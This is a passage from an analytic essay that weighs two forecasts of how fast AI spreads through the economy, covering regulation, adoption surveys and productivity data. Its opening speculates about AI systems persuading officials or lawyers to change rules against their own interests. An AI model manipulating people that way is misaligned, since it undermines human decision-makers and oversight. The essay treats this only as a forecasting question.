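That counts against the prediction, but only somewhat. The human persuaders had a cash incentive but were not professionals, and the participants lost small sums because they believed something false. Persuading someone to do what they know will hurt them is harder. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should stop at the human level, and asks whether someone who had only ever seen their native village could have predicted a persuader as good as Ronald Reagan. Perhaps not, but Reagan also had opponents, and an official lobbied by one AI can ask another to find the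 flaws in the first one's argument.

The critics' argument could hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion in some cases. Nobody at the FDA loses anything by accepting a reliable marker for fractures, so an honest argument with good data might persuade the agency. But the ownership rules for law firms protect lawyers' incomes, and lawyers have a large say in those rules, so an AI would have to persuade lawyers to act against their own interest or find a way around them.

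### Looser rules or new ones?

Governments have begun to use AI in rulemaking, though the evidence is patchy. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also notes that the formula behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs resembled what four popular AI models recommended. The government denied using AI, and the link remains unproven.

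*DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (The Washington Post, July 2025) describes a clearer case. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office set up by Trump, had built a tool to pick out federal rules for removal. The housing department used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, and an employee there said it made several errors. To repeal a rule, an American agency usually still has to publish the proposal, take public comments and defend the decision in court if someone sues, so AI sped up a step that was probably not the bottleneck.

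In none of these examples did an AI change a rule through its own influence. Both camps agree, in their joint statement in Asterisk, that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over government decisions. The *AI 2027* camp adds that handing some important decisions to AI might make sense later, once people have rigorously shown that the systems are safe.

More capable AI also gives people reasons to want new rules. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan warned AI researchers that the existing political backlash against AI would grow if they simply accepted that AI would take over much of their work.

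Governments also feel pressure not to slow AI down. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes a month in which fears about safety dominated public debate while Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins at superintelligence "wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to remove obstacles to AI.

The European Union has both loosened and tightened its AI rules. Its Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement could let AI spread sooner in some of the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread most slowly. The ban shows that a specific, visible harm can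 quickly lead to a new rule.

New rules could also slow the laboratories, where the critics expect the least resistance. Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate fully automated self-improvement than to limit computing power. He quotes a post in which OpenAI wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend partly on democratic choices. If, to use invented numbers again, reaching superintelligence took ten generations of models and a law required a 90-day wait before each, the waits would add about two and a half years. That is much less than the decades that electrification took, but more than half of the four years that Alexander expects between AGI and AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses.

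## What the spread of AI so far shows

Two observations would support self-accelerating diffusion: people adopting AI faster as it becomes more capable, and AI doing the work that used to hold adoption back, such as connecting itself to a firm's software. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but a count of users can't establish either one. It includes people who ask one question a week, and it doesn't show whether humans or AI did the work of fitting AI into people's jobs.

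### The 2025 dispute over the figures

In 2025 the two camps disagreed even about how fast AI was already spreading. The AI Futures Project wrote that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader correctly objected that the sample included only doctors who already used language models. The trade publication Fierce Healthcare and the physicians' network Sermo had polled a little over 100 doctors, all of whom had to use general-purpose language models to take part, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). When the publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, it found that fewer than one in five used AI to support clinical decisions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* (2025).

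The AI Futures Project also cited a rise in the share of legal professionals using AI, from 19% to 79% in one year. That suggests most of them had at least tried it, but not that AI did much of their work.

The figures Narayanan and Kapoor chose also have limits. The rise from 11% to 12% in doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion covers a single use, and the data end in 2024. Their figure of under 1% of ChatGPT users using "thinking" models on a given day was already out of date when they published it. They report in the same post that GPT-5's automatic model switcher had dramatically increased the use of thinking models. People had left the capability mostly unused for nearly a year before this change to the product spread it. This supports the distinction between deployment and diffusion, but it also shows that software can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption almost at once.

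Narayanan and Kapoor had a better case against a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are of little use until other people join, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Early growth also reflects curiosity. Threads, a social network, grew at least as fast at first and then disappointed. They add that ChatGPT had reached only 200 million users a year later, which they took as a sign that growth had slowed. If so, the slowdown didn't last, since OpenAI's latest total is six times that.

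### Many users, few hours

The numbers that both camps quoted most came from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Both figures can be true because most people used it rarely. If 30 out of 100 workers each use AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, it takes up only 60 of the group's 4,000 hours, or 1.5%.

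*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found the same pattern. More than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That's fair, but the critics then need other evidence that the hours matter, such as higher output.

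Bick and his colleagues have kept surveying Americans aged 18 to 64. The table combines their results with those of the US Census Bureau's survey of firms. The results from Bick and his colleagues come from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
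| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

The team has revised its August 2024 figure from 40% to 45%. The newer series on work hours doesn't continue the old 0.5% to 3.5% estimate, so the two don't form a single trend.

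Every measure has risen, but mostly because more people use AI. Dividing the AI-assisted hours by the number of weekly users gives a rough estimate of use per person, which rose from about 15% of working hours to about 16%. Users reported saving about 23 minutes per hour of use at first and 21 minutes later. This small fall means little, because they were estimating from memory and newcomers may get less out of AI. But the models improved enormously over the same period, and if that had made each hour of use much more valuable, the savings should have risen.

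### Firms are adopting faster

The Census Bureau's figures come closest to showing that diffusion is speeding up. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that about 10% had by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18% without any change in what firms were doing.

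Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that adoption rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 24 weeks to early May 2026 and by 5.1 points in the 22 weeks after that. Firms seem to have underestimated this growth. In surveys up to early May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but 24.6% were already using it by early October. Their plans had been more accurate a year earlier. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use in June matched this.

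Stronger models may have caused the speed-up, but adoption of an ordinary technology would also speed up at this stage. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as more people see others using the product, and levels off when few are left to convince. In percentage terms, AI adoption may even have grown faster before. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. It rose by about 42% in the eleven months or so after the question changed.

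The next year's figures will be harder to interpret. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its questions from October 2026, a change unrelated to how capable the software is. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

Other estimates of the share of firms using AI are much higher. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% used it, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) estimates from the company Ramp's payment data that more than half of businesses were paying for it in September 2026. Much of the difference comes from which firms the researchers count. In the Census figures, a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper,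 finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

### 2026 as a partial test

Narayanan and Kapoor expect social effects to stay gradual even when capability improves quickly, and capability did improve quickly in 2026. In the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that AI had found a proof of a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also cites the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

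People still chose these problems, so the word "independently" is open to dispute. Even so, the forecast already looks wrong, more than two years early. But both camps made it, and diffusion hardly matters in mathematics. A proof doesn't need customers, and a computer can check each attempt without waiting for events in the outside world.

The economy changed much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. These estimates cover the effect of spending on AI rather than using it. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, think the recent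 pickup in American productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov's survey saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

Science may be an exception. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that the share of American scientists' work hours assisted by AI rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. But the share was 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, so the figures for this group vary too much to be strong evidence.

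In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) looked at average growth and unemployment below 5%, and concluded that much of the evidence seems to fit the normal technology thesis. Later data haven't overturned that conclusion. But *AI 2027* also predicted gradual diffusion before strong AGI, so the same evidence fits that forecast. The evidence from 2026 does count against the simpler idea that any large jump in capability quickly transforms the economy.

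A year is also a short time for productivity to respond. Furman expects a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms learn to use a technology and then rises. In July he predicted that American productivity growth would rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, as Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). That would be a large gain by historical standards, but far below the 10% he says some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

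### Programmers and doctors

Software developers took up AI early. In a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow that the AI Futures Project cited in 2025, 62% of developers already used it to help write code. In Equitable Growth's data, collected between August 2025 and May 2026, around 80% of computer programmers used AI.

AI has spread quickly in medicine too, despite much heavier regulation. 81% of American doctors now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (Pennic 2026, *AMA Survey*). Health care businesses are also slightly more likely than the average firm to use it.

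The contrast appears in what doctors use AI for. When asked about their main uses and priorities, 65% named documentation and 43% named support for clinical decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption*. But the old figure of 12% for second opinions probably understates how often doctors now consult AI. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical questions, estimates that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

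Medical secretaries have been much slower to adopt AI. Judging by their tasks, researchers predicted that 61% would use it, but only 16.8% do. Bick and his colleagues found similar shortfalls in prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the risk of serious errors matter. By contrast, 70.9% of special education teachers use AI, about twice the predicted share. The team suggests that workers often find unexpected uses when they can decide how to do their own work. A medical secretary, however, can't decide alone to send patients' records to a chatbot. So workers' freedom to decide for themselves seems to matter more than whether their field is regulated.

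### Does low revenue mean missing capability?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejected slow diffusion as an explanation for AI's small economic effect, calling it "cope" for missing capabilities. He argued that because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. He put the AI laboratories' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of what such AI would bring in, and concluded that their models were nowhere near as capable as people.

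Revenue has since grown very fast. Carollo and colleagues write that by mid-2026, the companies that make AI models accounted for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. But that is still far less than the wages of all knowledge workers, so Patel's observation still holds.

His conclusion is less secure, because revenue depends on price as well as use. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If developers passed all of that gain on to customers through lower prices, use could triple while revenue stayed flat. A lack of capability also can't explain why, in most occupations, some people use AI while most of their colleagues don't, even though they do similar work and can buy the same models.

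A rough calculation suggests that wider adoption alone would close little of the revenue gap. If every American worker relied on AI as much as today's weekly users do, it would help with about 16% of work hours instead of 6.3%. That is two and a half times as much use, but the gap Patel was trying to explain is a factor of ten thousand. Closing most of it would therefore require people to use AI far more deeply than even regular users do now. That deeper use might depend on better models, as Patel thinks, or on firms reorganising, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

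### Who does the work of fitting AI in?

AI has done integration work in some small cases. Furman used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to work interactively with the Federal Reserve's economic model, a set of 284 equations available as computer code, and estimate the effects of the data centre boom. Willison had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turn the Census Bureau's data into a chart. AI saved both experts some of the work of using another tool or a spreadsheet, which is the sort of help a firm wants from its IT department. But both men already knew what they wanted, and neither needed an organisation to change.

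Inside firms, though, most of the evidence suggests that people still do the work of putting AI to use. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as John Deere. Furman said in July that some firms had hired many people to find out how to use AI and hadn't yet succeeded, so they were putting in more hours for the same output. He said most firms hadn't used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% had worked out how to gain a lot from it.

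Individual workers also still have to learn how to use AI. Bick and his colleagues find that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that learning takes time. If AI were taking over the work of learning, beginners should need less and less time to catch up with experienced users.

All this evidence comes from AI that depends on people to find uses for it and fit it in, while the claim about self-accelerating diffusion concerns AI that doesn't. The building-supplies wholesaler might let today's AI only sort invoices, then hand the books to a much better system within a week. Or the owner might refuse the better system too, because nobody will accept liability for its mistakes. The low use among medical secretaries makes refusal more plausible, since a smarter model wouldn't by itself change the privacy rules. But surveys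 of today's users can't show whether a superintelligence could persuade someone to change those rules.
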